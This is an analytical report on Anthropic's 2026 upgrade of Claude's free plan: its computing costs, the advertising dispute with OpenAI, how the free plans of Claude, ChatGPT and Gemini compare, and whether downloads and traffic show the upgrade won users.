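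Anthropic's total computing spending gives a rough ceiling on the cost of a free chat. Sacra's figures imply that the company spent about $3.4 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, when it upgraded the free plan, or 72 cents per dollar of revenue. That includes training new models and serving free users, so serving paying customers must have cost less than 72 cents per dollar of revenue on average. If free chats cost about as much to run as paid ones, the cached twenty-turn chat, priced at 25 cents through the API, cost Anthropic less than 18 cents. The estimate is loose because it averages over very different products and because subscribers don't pay by the token.

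If fifty million free users each had one such chat a week, their use would be worth about $160 million a quarter at the API price with caching, or 5% of what Anthropic spent on computing in early 2026. If each also made one spreadsheet a week, the total would more than double. Ordinary free chat is therefore unlikely to have been one of Anthropic's largest costs, unless people used it far more heavily. File creation, long documents and constant thinking could make free use a substantial cost.

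Anthropic's computing costs have fallen relative to revenue as the company has grown, though not steadily. Parekh's *AI* (2026), an issue of his investment newsletter, puts them at $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that they rose to 58 cents in the third quarter.

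Anthropic's total loss is a poor measure of the cost of free use. The company lost $104.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but Strauss and O'Reilly attribute $94.3 billion of that to accounting charges for convertible notes and similar contracts, whose recorded cost rose with the company's valuation. The loss from operations was $1.3 billion.

### Scarce computing capacity and the free allowance

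The cost of a free message also depends on when the user sends it. Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that has to pay for its planes whether or not the seats are full. A free chat costs Anthropic little extra when it has spare capacity, but when it has none, the chat can slow down a paying customer's work or force the company to rent more computers.

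Computing capacity bought at short notice was expensive in 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that capacity under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts. The company spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter. That spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

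Because the free allowance varies with demand, Anthropic can reduce it when paying customers need the computers and raise it at quiet times. The company says it may change limits to manage capacity. It also listed changing usage limits among the risks to its business in its S-1, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026).

Demand rose sharply just after the free upgrade. Anthropic's revenue was 144% higher in the second quarter than in the first, while its computing costs rose 64%. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha, reported in the spring that many subscribers were frustrated because they were reaching their limits much faster. It attributed this to the surge in demand, but gave no measurements and did not discuss the free plan.

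Free users' allowance probably shrank during that surge too. Anthropic had little reason to protect it while subscribers were running short of usage, and because the allowance wasn't fixed, the company could reduce it without announcing a new number. The size of any reduction in March or April is unknown. The upgrade may therefore have given free users a better model and more tools, but with fewer messages than they had in February.

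Free users also missed at least one later increase in usage limits. When Anthropic gained capacity through a partnership with SpaceX, it raised the limits only for Pro, Max and Team subscribers, according to SlashGear.

Anthropic has arranged for far more computing capacity in future. Its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion by the November amendment, and Sacra says $69.8 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the company to need even more. The extra capacity would make a larger free allowance possible, but Anthropic could also use it for training or for paying customers.

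### The case for giving Claude away without advertising

Most companies that give away an expensive online service sell advertising beside it. Anthropic has promised not to, and Rijo notes that it never mentions advertising in the S-1. Each free message therefore costs Anthropic money without directly earning any, so the company has to recover the cost of the free plan in some other way.

Subscriptions are the obvious way to cover the cost of free use. If a million free users each have one cached twenty-question chat a week, their use would cost $13 million a year at the API price. A Pro subscriber who pays monthly brings in $240 a year, so about 54,000 of the million, or 5.4%, would have to subscribe to cover that. If half of each fee went to serving the subscriber, nearly 11% would have to subscribe. Anthropic's costs are lower than the API price, which would bring both percentages down.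 Without the actual conversion rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether the free plan pays for itself through subscriptions.

Subscriptions are also a small part of the business, bringing in $6.9 billion, or 21% of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Customers who pay by usage brought in the rest. The free plan may be more valuable as an introduction to Claude for people who later ask their employer to buy it. Rijo reports that enterprise users who don't write code average less than $75 a month, which is still several times the price of Pro.

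Programmers spend the most. Hobart calculates in *Understanding Anthropic* (2026) that the heaviest 5% of enterprise Claude Code users each spend at least about 20 times as much a month as enterprise users who don't use the tool. Free users have no access to Claude Code, so giving them chat and spreadsheets takes little away from Anthropic's most profitable sales. But without Claude Code, the free plan is also an indirect way to find the customers who spend the most.

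Anthropic benefits from free users even if they never pay. Its plan table lists model training as "Opt-out" for the free plan, so the company can use their chats to improve its models unless they opt out. Paid individual plans have the same setting, so this isn't a special condition of free use. Free users also test new models on everyday tasks that business customers may rarely give them.

Public benefit may also be part of the reason. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. This lets them support a free plan that earns less than other uses of the same computers, but doesn't require them to offer one.

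The strongest argument against free use is that computing capacity is scarce. In a quarter when Anthropic spent $5 billion on costly short-term capacity, every computer that served free users was unavailable to someone willing to pay. About 11,900 large customers produced 74% of its revenue over the previous twelve months, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time while the company's commitments stay fixed. Losing a few large customers to slow service could cost more than the free plan earns. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott called Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". If he is right, the company would do better to spend the money on business customers.

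His argument is less persuasive when capacity is idle, since Anthropic has already paid for it. The company can also afford a modest free plan, as Mowshowitz puts its cash and short-term investments at about $131 billion in the middle of the year. A limited plan makes commercial sense if it brings in even a moderate number of subscribers and business customers. A generous plan is harder to justify because, without advertising, Anthropic earns nothing extra when free users send more messages. It therefore has a standing reason to improve the model and the tools while keeping the allowance small.

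## Free plans compared: Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI and Google also pay for every free message, but they can recover the cost in ways Anthropic doesn't. OpenAI began showing ads to free ChatGPT users two days before Anthropic opened its tools to free users, and Google can fund Gemini with revenue from its other businesses. Partly for that reason, the three companies limit different things on their free plans.

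### The free plans in mid-February 2026

In February, ChatGPT's free default was GPT-5.2 Instant, a version for quick answers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), free users could also choose Thinking, which reasons for longer, from a menu. Gemini's free users had a quick model called Fast and what Google called "basic access" to two stronger options, Thinking and Pro. The Gemini column below comes mainly from an April 2026 version of a help page, the closest official record to February, so some details may have been different in February. A dash means that the companies' plan and help pages don't cover that point.

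| Mid-February 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | Sonnet 4.6, from 17 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | Fast |
| Stronger model | No | Thinking, on request | Thinking and Pro, limited |
| Message cap | No official number | 10 per five hours, last official figure from August 2025 | No official number |
| After the cap | Wait or subscribe | Continue with a smaller model | Continue with Fast |
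| File creation | Excel, Word, PowerPoint, PDF | – | Slides; other formats – |
| Connections to other services | Yes | Yes, varying by plan and region | – |
| Memory between chats | Not until 2 March | Yes | – |
| Image generation | None listed | Yes, no official number | 20 a day |
| Long research reports | No | Yes, no official number | 5 a month |
| Advertising | No | Test in the United States from 9 February | No |
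| Use of chats for training | – | Health chats exempt; general rule – | – |

OpenAI's last official figure for the message cap is six months older than the rest of its column. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) cites an OpenAI support document that allowed ten GPT-5 messages every five hours and one Thinking message a day. FreeAcademy's *ChatGPT Free Plan* (2026) reports that the ten-message cap still applied to GPT-5.2 in February. That guide isn't very reliable, since it says free users didn't have Thinking and gives the fallback model a different name from OpenAI's. But Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026), which cites OpenAI's help centre, gives the same cap for March, so the figure is probably right.

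ChatGPT's limit of ten messages before it switches to a weaker model is at the bottom of the range that outsiders estimated for Claude. For many users, what happened after they reached the limit mattered more. Someone with thirty short questions in an afternoon could ask ChatGPT all of them, but a weaker model would answer the last twenty. Claude might have given them better answers to the first fifteen or twenty, then none until the limit reset.

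Of the three free plans, Claude's was the strongest for working with documents. Its context window held 200,000 tokens, about six times the 32,000 that Google gave free users. The choir treasurer's first budget request, at roughly 38,000 tokens, would not have fitted into a free Gemini chat. If Zenken's figure of three uploads every 24 hours is correct, she would have needed several days to upload twelve bank statements to ChatGPT.

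In other respects Anthropic was catching up. OpenAI had opened its app directory to all logged-in users on 18 December 2025, eight weeks before Anthropic made connectors free. The directory includes what OpenAI used to call connectors. ChatGPT's free users also had memory, image generation and deep research. Anthropic kept its counterpart to deep research, Research mode, for subscribers.

The default models are harder to rank. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had similar overall test scores, but free ChatGPT users mostly got the Instant version and had limited access to Thinking. Free Claude users probably had no extended thinking. Sonnet 4.6 was stronger for office documents, while ChatGPT's free plan was more complete for everyday use.

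### The advertising dispute, from January to 11 February

OpenAI confirmed on 16 January that it would put ads into ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026). Anthropic responded on 4 February by promising to keep Claude ad-free. In *Claude is a space to think*, it ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, answers influenced by advertisers, and unrequested product placements.

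The same day, Anthropic released four commercials that mocked the idea of ads in AI conversations, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). Two of them were for the Super Bowl on 8 February. In one commercial, a young man asks a muscular trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer answers like a chatbot, asks for personal details, and then advertises insoles with a discount code. The commercial doesn't mention ChatGPT.

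Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X before the game. He called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", because they depicted something that OpenAI's main principle for ads ruled out. OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote: "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." Fortune (2026) described the exchange as part of a rivalry that had moved beyond model performance to brand and trust.

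OpenAI started testing ads on Monday 9 February with some logged-in US adults on the Free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. Two days later, Anthropic announced the free tools with the words "No ads in sight". Altman's reply came a week before that announcement, so it was not a response to the free tools.

### The argument against ads in an assistant

Anthropic argued that people share more with an assistant than with a search engine. According to its own analysis, an appreciable share of conversations with Claude concern sensitive or personal matters, where it said an ad would be out of place.

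Its main argument is that ads change an assistant's incentives. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads has reason only to explore causes such as stress or habits, while one that earns money from ads also has reason to look for something to sell. The two aims will often lead to the same advice, but when they don't, the user may be unable to tell which shaped the answer. With search results, people can at least compare the paid entries with the rest.

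Anthropic also objected to ads that appear beside an answer without affecting it. Such ads make it profitable to keep people chatting and coming back often, even though the most useful conversation may be short. The company added that researchers still don't understand well how the goals given to a model turn into behaviour, so training one inside an advertising business could have unpredictable results.

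Anthropic conceded that opt-in or more transparent advertising might avoid some of these problems, but it expected advertising to spread once revenue targets depended on it. It also did not rule out changing its position, and promised to explain its reasons if it ever needed to "revisit this approach". It does not object to commerce as such, and plans to let Claude make purchases and bookings when the user asks.

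### The argument that ads pay for access

OpenAI wrote in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and that keeping the Free and Go plans fast and reliable takes a lot of infrastructure. The company argues that ads help pay for this infrastructure, so people who can't afford a subscription get a better assistant. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its estimated computing costs at more than $9 billion, with far higher spending planned.

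Altman wrote that access to AI gives people agency and that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI also had to reach billions who can't pay. He claimed that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States. He also accused Anthropic of wanting to control what people do with AI, and now other companies' business models.

OpenAI set rules to address the risk that ads pose to ChatGPT's advice. It labels ads, separates them from the answer and keeps them away from topics such as health and politics. Advertisers see total views and clicks but not conversations. Users can turn off personalisation, buy an ad-free plan, or stay on the free plan without ads but with fewer messages. OpenAI also argued that ads can be useful, since people often ask ChatGPT for help deciding what to buy.

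Altman was right that the commercial didn't depict OpenAI's plan, because the trainer in it works a product into his advice, which a rule OpenAI had already announced forbids. But Anthropic also objects to ads kept separate from the answers, because they create an incentive to keep people talking, and the rule doesn't address that. OpenAI lists a principle against optimising for time spent, but outsiders can't check whether the company follows it.

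His line about rich people ignored Claude's free plan, but it was fairer about scale and the price of upgrading. Anthropic's cheapest paid plan cost $20 a month, while ChatGPT Go cost $8, according to Zenken. Anthropic said in its February post that it might offer cheaper subscriptions, but its plan table in late November still had nothing between Free and Pro.

Neither company published evidence on whether ads change an assistant's advice. In March OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no numbers. Trust is also an imperfect test, because people can trust advice that has become slightly worse.

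### ChatGPT's advertising from March to December

OpenAI began expanding the ads beyond the United States in April, to Australia, New Zealand and Canada, and added the United Kingdom in June. By 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries and the number of advertisers so far at over 100,000. There had been 20,000 advertisers in late August. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a total of 83 countries, but its September figure of 63 plus the 26 new countries makes 89.

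Revenue grew about as fast. Companies often express it as an annualised run rate, which multiplies a recent period up to a full year.

| Time in 2026 | Annualised ad revenue |
|---|---|
| March | $100 million |
| 31 August | $1 billion |
| Before the holiday season | $2 billion |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | $3 billion |

The March figure comes from EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* and the August one from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the last two figures at an industry event, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The final figure follows one of the busiest shopping days of the year and may not hold.

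OpenAI's actual ad revenue for 2026 will be much lower than the latest rate. If revenue rose steadily between these dates and December stays at the $3 billion pace, the total will be roughly $0.9 billion. The Daily Upside reports that in April OpenAI expected $2.5 billion. Advertisers had mixed experiences. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that days before the August announcement, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that the ads weren't performing.

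These sums are large for a new business, but at the pre-holiday rate of $2 billion a year, they come to only about $1.70 a year for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users. That would pay for about 200 short questions at the API price of Sonnet 4.6, or fewer than four a week. The figure is higher per person who sees ads, since the user count includes subscribers and people in countries without them. Even so, ads at this level can more easily cover many answers from a small, cheap model than from a large one.

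In February, OpenAI wrote that it would show the ad most relevant to the chat. By October, its *Ads in ChatGPT* also listed advertisers' bids as a factor. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that works out what a user wants over several turns of a conversation, followed by an auction among advertisers. OpenAI was also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, and some of its ads now reached people who had not logged in.

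Anthropic had predicted that advertising would spread in this way and that the boundary between ads and answers would blur. There is no sign of blurring so far. OpenAI still keeps ads apart from answers and runs them on separate systems from the chat model. An independent test could check for blurring by comparing ChatGPT's product advice in countries with and without ads, or on accounts that see ads and accounts that have opted out.

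### Google's other income and other products

Search Engine Journal reported in February that Google was running ads in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results, but had denied for the second time in two months that it planned ads for Gemini. Google can therefore earn advertising money from AI answers without putting ads in its assistant. Claude and Gemini both offered free chat without ads that month, though Google had made no promise like Anthropic's.

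Google also sells Gemini bundled with other services. Its plan page from early December, *Get more out of Gemini*, lists a $4.99 subscription with 400 GB of storage and twice the free plan's Gemini usage. The $19.99 plan adds more storage and a YouTube subscription. Someone who subscribes because they ran out of space for photos may get a better AI model without looking for one, and part of the fee would have been worth paying for the storage alone.

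Google can place Gemini in Gmail, Docs, Chrome and Search, which people already use. Anthropic has to persuade the same people to open a separate app. Its connectors are partly a way to reach the files they keep with Google or Microsoft. But Google reserves much of this for subscribers. Gemini in Gmail and the tool that carries out tasks in Chrome both require at least the $4.99 plan.

Google limits Gemini's free plan even though it has other income. In September 2025, free users could generate or edit 100 images a day and send five prompts a day to the Pro model, according to 9to5Google's *Google details Gemini's daily prompt and image gen/edit usage limits*. By April 2026, Google had lowered the image limit to 20 a day and replaced the five-prompt limit with "basic access", without giving a number. Google warns that when capacity runs short, it may first cut limits for people without a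 Pro or Ultra plan.

### The free plans at the end of 2026

By the end of the year ChatGPT and Claude had moved in opposite directions. In May OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default for everyone, so free users had the same default model as subscribers. OpenAI limited free use of the model over a five-hour period but no longer said what the limit was. In August it moved free users to GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest of three sizes, and soon afterwards made text chats unlimited.

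The table uses Anthropic's plan table of 25 November and the other two companies' pages from October to early December.

| Late 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Chosen automatically, not named |
| Stronger model | No | Not in chat; Luna can think for longer | Named Gemini 4 models only on paid plans |
| Message cap | Five-hour and weekly, no official number | None for everyday text, subject to checks for abuse | Five-hour and weekly, no official number |
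| After the cap | Wait or subscribe | Wait, for tools that have a limit | Wait or subscribe |
| File creation | Yes | Yes, with limits | Canvas; file formats – |
| Connections to other services | Yes | Yes, varying by plan and region | – |
| Memory between chats | Yes | Yes | – |
| Image generation | None listed | Yes, no official number | Yes, no official number |
| Long research reports | No | Yes, no official number | Yes, no official number |
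| Advertising | No | In many countries | None mentioned |
| Use of chats for training | Unless the user opts out | User setting | – |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still listed GPT-5.6 Luna and unlimited text in early December, with separate limits for data analysis, uploads and images. ChatGPT's plan is clearly the most generous of the three for someone who asks many short questions, but a stronger model with fewer messages may be more useful to someone who wants one difficult spreadsheet.

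How the companies make money helps explain the difference. Every ChatGPT message gives OpenAI another chance to show an ad, whereas an extra free message on Claude earns Anthropic nothing. ChatGPT users who turn ads off without paying get fewer messages and lose tools such as image generation and deep research.

Google's limits now work much like Anthropic's, with an allowance that resets every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. Google publishes the ratios between its plans (the $19.99 plan has four times the free allowance), but not the size of the free allowance.

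ChatGPT's free plan also included some of the agent features that Anthropic reserves for subscribers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free users can use GPT-5.6 Terra, the mid-sized model, in Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers. Since August they have also been able to schedule up to three tasks, each running at most once a day. It is less clear whether they can use Work, OpenAI's agent for longer office tasks. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reported limited free use through the desktop app, but OpenAI's later table of models lists Work only for paid plans.

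### Training on free users' chats

Free Claude users have to opt out in the settings if they don't want their chats used for training. Anthropic doesn't train on Team and Enterprise customers' chats by default.

OpenAI also lets ChatGPT users decide whether it uses their content to improve its models. It excludes connected medical records, and conversations that use them, from training and ad targeting. Google promises business customers that it won't train on their data, but its plan page includes no such promise for personal accounts.

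Anthropic's use of chats for training doesn't contradict its February promise not to sell users' attention or data to advertisers. Training and ad targeting carry different risks. Text used in training may influence a model for years, while ad targeting affects what a person sees that day, in a conversation they may have thought was private. Free ChatGPT users may be subject to both. They can turn off personalised ads but may still see ads that match the current chat.

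### Willison's comparison of the free models

On 28 September, the day Sonnet 5.5 became Claude's free default, Willison briefly compared it with the Luna model in free ChatGPT and concluded that Anthropic had "a much more capable free offering". His judgement was about the models. He published one result from Claude's free plan and none from ChatGPT's, and he didn't mention Gemini.

The conclusion is plausible because Sonnet is Anthropic's third-largest class, above Haiku, while Luna is OpenAI's smallest size. There was also a gap before Luna. GPT-5.5 Instant and Sonnet 4.6 were both free defaults in May and June, and GPT-5.5 Instant scored more than eight points lower in Epoch AI's September data.

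Later OpenAI releases did not close the gap for free users. A newer small model, GPT-6 Luna, was already out when Willison wrote, but free ChatGPT still ran on GPT-5.6 Luna in December. OpenAI gave GPT-6 in chat to subscribers and business customers. Free users can use Thinking to make the model reason for longer on a hard question, which narrows the gap somewhat, but they are still using GPT-5.6 Luna.

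Google's free plan is harder to judge because it offers only "auto model selection", which may or may not ever use a Gemini 4 model. Google ties each of its three Gemini 4 models (Hydrogen, Neon and Carbon) to a paid plan. No published comparison tests Sonnet 5.5 against whatever free Gemini users get.

Willison's judgement therefore still held in comparison with ChatGPT in early December, at least for ordinary chat, but it doesn't cover everything in either plan. Free ChatGPT users had image generation, unlimited text messages and a coding agent with a larger model than Luna.

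### Did OpenAI or Google respond to the February upgrade?

OpenAI improved its free plan several times after February. The main changes were:

- 3 March: GPT-5.3 Instant, two weeks after Sonnet 4.6
- 18 March: GPT-5.4 mini for free users who choose Thinking
- 5 May: GPT-5.5 Instant, and ChatGPT inside Excel and Google Sheets with limited free use
- 14 May: a library for files that users upload or create
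- 6 July: ChatGPT inside PowerPoint
- August: GPT-5.6 Luna, unlimited text chats and scheduled tasks

Going by the dates alone, any of these could be a response to Anthropic. OpenAI had already replaced its main chat model in November and December, so GPT-5.3 Instant may not have been one, even though its timing is the most suggestive. The 82-day gap before GPT-5.3 was also longer than the gap before GPT-5.2. A company can bring a release forward, but it can't develop a new model in two weeks.

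OpenAI's spreadsheet and presentation tools come closer to what Anthropic had made free. But they arrived three to five months later, and OpenAI launched them for paying customers as well, which suggests a general product plan. OpenAI didn't have to match Anthropic on connectors or memory, since free ChatGPT users already had both.

Unlimited text was the largest change, and advertising explains it better than competition with Anthropic does. OpenAI made the change in the month its ad revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion, and with a model that costs less to run. That explanation is also an inference, because the release notes give no reason for the change, and they don't mention Anthropic in connection with any of these changes. On 4 February, a week before the free tools appeared, Altman had also promised "more intelligence" at lower prices, so the later improvements fit a policy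 OpenAI had already stated.

Anthropic's announcement referred to ads, which suggests that it was responding to OpenAI. No comparable evidence shows that OpenAI changed anything in response to Anthropic. Such evidence could include a statement from an executive, an internal document, or the sudden free release of a tool that OpenAI had planned to keep paid.

The available evidence doesn't establish whether Google added Skills to its free plan before or after Claude's upgrade. The plan page listed the feature in December but doesn't show when Google added it. Anthropic's skill format was already an open standard before the upgrade, so Google could have adopted the idea without reacting to Claude's free plan. Google's tighter image limit in April would be an odd response to a more generous rival.

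## Downloads, traffic and surveys: did the upgrade win users?

Claude gained users quickly in early 2026, but there is little public evidence that the free upgrade brought in most of them. Daily downloads had roughly tripled before Sonnet 4.6 came out, and most of the growth in web visits came after Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department at the end of February. The upgrade may still have helped, especially in keeping people who arrived for other reasons. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure how much it helped, because so much else happened in the same four weeks.

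### What each figure counts

A download is one installation of an app, even if the person never opens it again. A store rank compares an app's recent downloads with those of other apps, so it can improve just because other apps' downloads slowed. A visit is one session on a website, and one person may make dozens in a month. Active users are the people who used a product at least once in a given day, week or month, and a sign-up is a new account. These measures can't be reliably converted into one another.

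Most of the published figures are estimates by outside firms. Appfigures and Sensor Tower estimate app downloads and rankings. Similarweb estimates web visits and app use from panels, samples of activity that it scales up to the whole population. These estimates don't separate free users from paying ones. Anthropic has exact counts of both, but in February and March it published mostly percentages.

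### The calendar of competing causes

*Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026), a post for Appfigures, gives estimated daily downloads for the weeks around the upgrade. The ranks in the table are for Apple's US App Store. Most come from Sensor Tower, as reported in AIScroll's *Claude Hits No. 1 on the App Store*. The 8 February rank comes from an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*, and the 13 February rank comes from the website AIChief.

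| Date in 2026 | Event | Downloads a day | US App Store rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | – | 63,000 | – |
| 30 January | – | – | 131 |
| 4–5 February | Anthropic's commercials appear online; Opus 4.6 | 116,000 | – |
| 8 February | Super Bowl | Over 170,000 | 42 |
| 9 February | OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT | – | – |
| 11 February | Free tools | – | – |
| 13 February | – | – | 7 |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 becomes the free default | 225,000 | – |
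| 25 February | Defense Department dispute escalates | – | 6 |
| 27 February | Anthropic loses its Pentagon contract; OpenAI signs one | – | 2 |
| 28 February | – | – | 1 |
| 2 March | Free memory | – | 1 |

Ariel dates the figure of 116,000 only to early February, when Anthropic began promoting its commercials on social media.

### Downloads rose before the upgrade

About two-thirds of the rise in daily downloads from the January level to the peak of 225,000 had happened by Super Bowl Sunday, three days before Anthropic opened the tools to free users. Ariel estimates that downloads in the week of 8 to 14 February were 211% above their mid-January level, which implies an average of about 196,000 a day. By that measure, four-fifths of the rise had happened before Sonnet 4.6 was publicly released.

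The peak was on 17 February, the day of the launch and nine days after the Super Bowl. Ariel credits it to word of mouth and press coverage of the Super Bowl commercial, and doesn't mention Sonnet 4.6. The new model is at least as good an explanation for a peak on that date. But the peak was only 15% above the previous week's average, so even if the launch caused the whole difference, its effect was much smaller than the earlier growth.

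App Store ranks show a similar pattern. Claude was seventh four days before Sonnet 4.6 came out and sixth eight days after. Rank is a coarse measure near the top of the chart, where an app may need many more downloads to gain one place, but Claude did not jump after the launch as it did around the Super Bowl and the Pentagon dispute.

The rise was also specific to Claude. Ariel finds that between a week in mid-January and the week of the Super Bowl, downloads of ChatGPT fell 2%, Gemini 12%, Grok 15% and Perplexity 18%. This rules out a general rush to AI apps, but it doesn't show which of several news items about Claude people were responding to. *Anthropic's Super Bowl ads mocking AI with ads helped push Claude's app* (Perez, 2026) credited the commercials and Opus 4.6, which free users couldn't use.

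The commercial may get too much credit as well. AIChief reports an Appfigures estimate of 148,000 US downloads from 8 to 10 February, about 49,000 a day and 32% more than in the previous three days. Worldwide downloads on the day of the game were at least 107,000 above their January level. Even if the commercial prompted every US download that day, more than half of the increase must have come from other countries, where few people watch the Super Bowl. Some of the new users there will have seen the commercials online. Others may have come for Opus 4.6, or because Claude was already growing.

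Claude was already gaining users before February. TechCrunch's *Claude's consumer growth surge continues after Pentagon deal debacle* cites Similarweb estimates that daily active users of Claude's phone apps rose from about 4 million at the start of the year to 5 million at the beginning of February, then to 11.3 million by 2 March. Particle.news' *Super Bowl Ads Propel Claude Into App Store Top 10* cites data from the bank BNP Paribas showing a smaller rise after the Super Bowl, with daily active users up about 11% and site visits up 6.5%.

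### Web visits grew most in March and April

Similarweb's monthly estimates of traffic to claude.ai show when most of the growth came. The January and April figures are from *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026), the February figure is from The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* (2026), and the later ones are from a compilation by the marketing company SeoProfy (2026). Dividing each figure by the number of days in the month makes the months comparable.

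| Month in 2026 | Visits to claude.ai | Visits a day | New free default during the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 203 million | 6.5 million | – |
| February | 290 million | 10.4 million | Sonnet 4.6, on the 17th |
| April | 824 million | 27.5 million | – |
| May | 953 million | 30.7 million | – |
| June | 947 million | 31.6 million | Sonnet 5, on the 30th |
| July | 969 million | 31.3 million | – |
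| August | 950 million | 30.6 million | – |
| September | 1.01 billion | 33.7 million | Sonnet 5.5, on the 28th |

Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) dates the start of the steep rise to February and reports that visits roughly doubled in each of the next two months. The figures in the table show slower growth of 69% a month. Either way, visits grew far more in March and April than in February.

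AIgazine (2026) reports 13 million visits a day in late February, which may already include the first days of the Pentagon dispute. Even so, the rise to that level makes up less than a third of the increase between January and April. Comscore, a second measurement firm, found the same timing. Its March ranking of consumer chatbots, cited by PPC Land (2026), shows Claude growing 130.1% from February.

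AIgazine also reports that ChatGPT's visits fell 6.5% from January to February, but this is because February is three days shorter. ChatGPT's visits per day rose by about 3.5%, and Claude's rose by 58%. The monthly totals therefore give no evidence that Claude's growth in February reduced the use of ChatGPT, though Parallaxa's *Claude Surges Past ChatGPT in Downloads After Anthropic's Pentagon Standoff* took the drop as a sign that it did.

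### The dispute with the Defense Department

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", which could include surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), Anthropic lost its contract on Friday 27 February, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the next day. Hours after Hegseth called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

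The best evidence of people's motives comes from these days, when some users explained what they were doing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*, describes users spreading the message "Cancel ChatGPT" and posting guides to deleting their accounts and moving to Claude. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775% on the Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Parallaxa cites a report that uninstalls of the app rose 295%. These reactions concerned OpenAI's contract, not Claude's free plan. But people who post about a boycott are a small and unusually motivated group, and many others may have just seen Claude in the news and tried it.

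Fast Company (2026) suggests that the Super Bowl commercial may have started the surge. The two causes could have worked together, since a person who had heard of Claude three weeks earlier was more likely to think of it when looking for a replacement. The free upgrade may also have mattered more in March than in February. Someone leaving ChatGPT would have found a free assistant that could make files and connect to other services, and might have given up sooner on January's free plan.

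Anthropic's own figures cover all these events together. Around 1 March the company said that free active users had increased by more than 60% since January and that paying subscribers had more than doubled. Reports differ on what it said about daily sign-ups. Quiroz-Gutierrez says they had quadrupled since the start of the year, while The AI Report's *Anthropic's Claude Chatbot Climbs to No. 1 on Apple's U.S. App Store* says they had tripled since November. Both could be right if sign-ups fell over the winter holidays. According to 9to5Google, Anthropic later said that more than a million people were signing up every day, but it did not say how many stayed.

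Another difficulty is that demand can prompt an upgrade. Free memory arrived on Monday 2 March, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) describes it as an attempt to keep the newcomers who had created "unprecedented demand" over the previous few days. Anthropic had also just introduced an easier way to import chat histories from other assistants. Demand prompted this improvement, or at least its timing, but a chart with free memory marked at the start of March and rapid growth on either side could easily suggest that free memory caused the growth.

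### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

Comparing figures from before and after the upgrade measures its effect if nothing else changed and the earlier figures were steady. Neither was true in February 2026, so any estimate of the effect depends almost entirely on what one assumes about the other causes.

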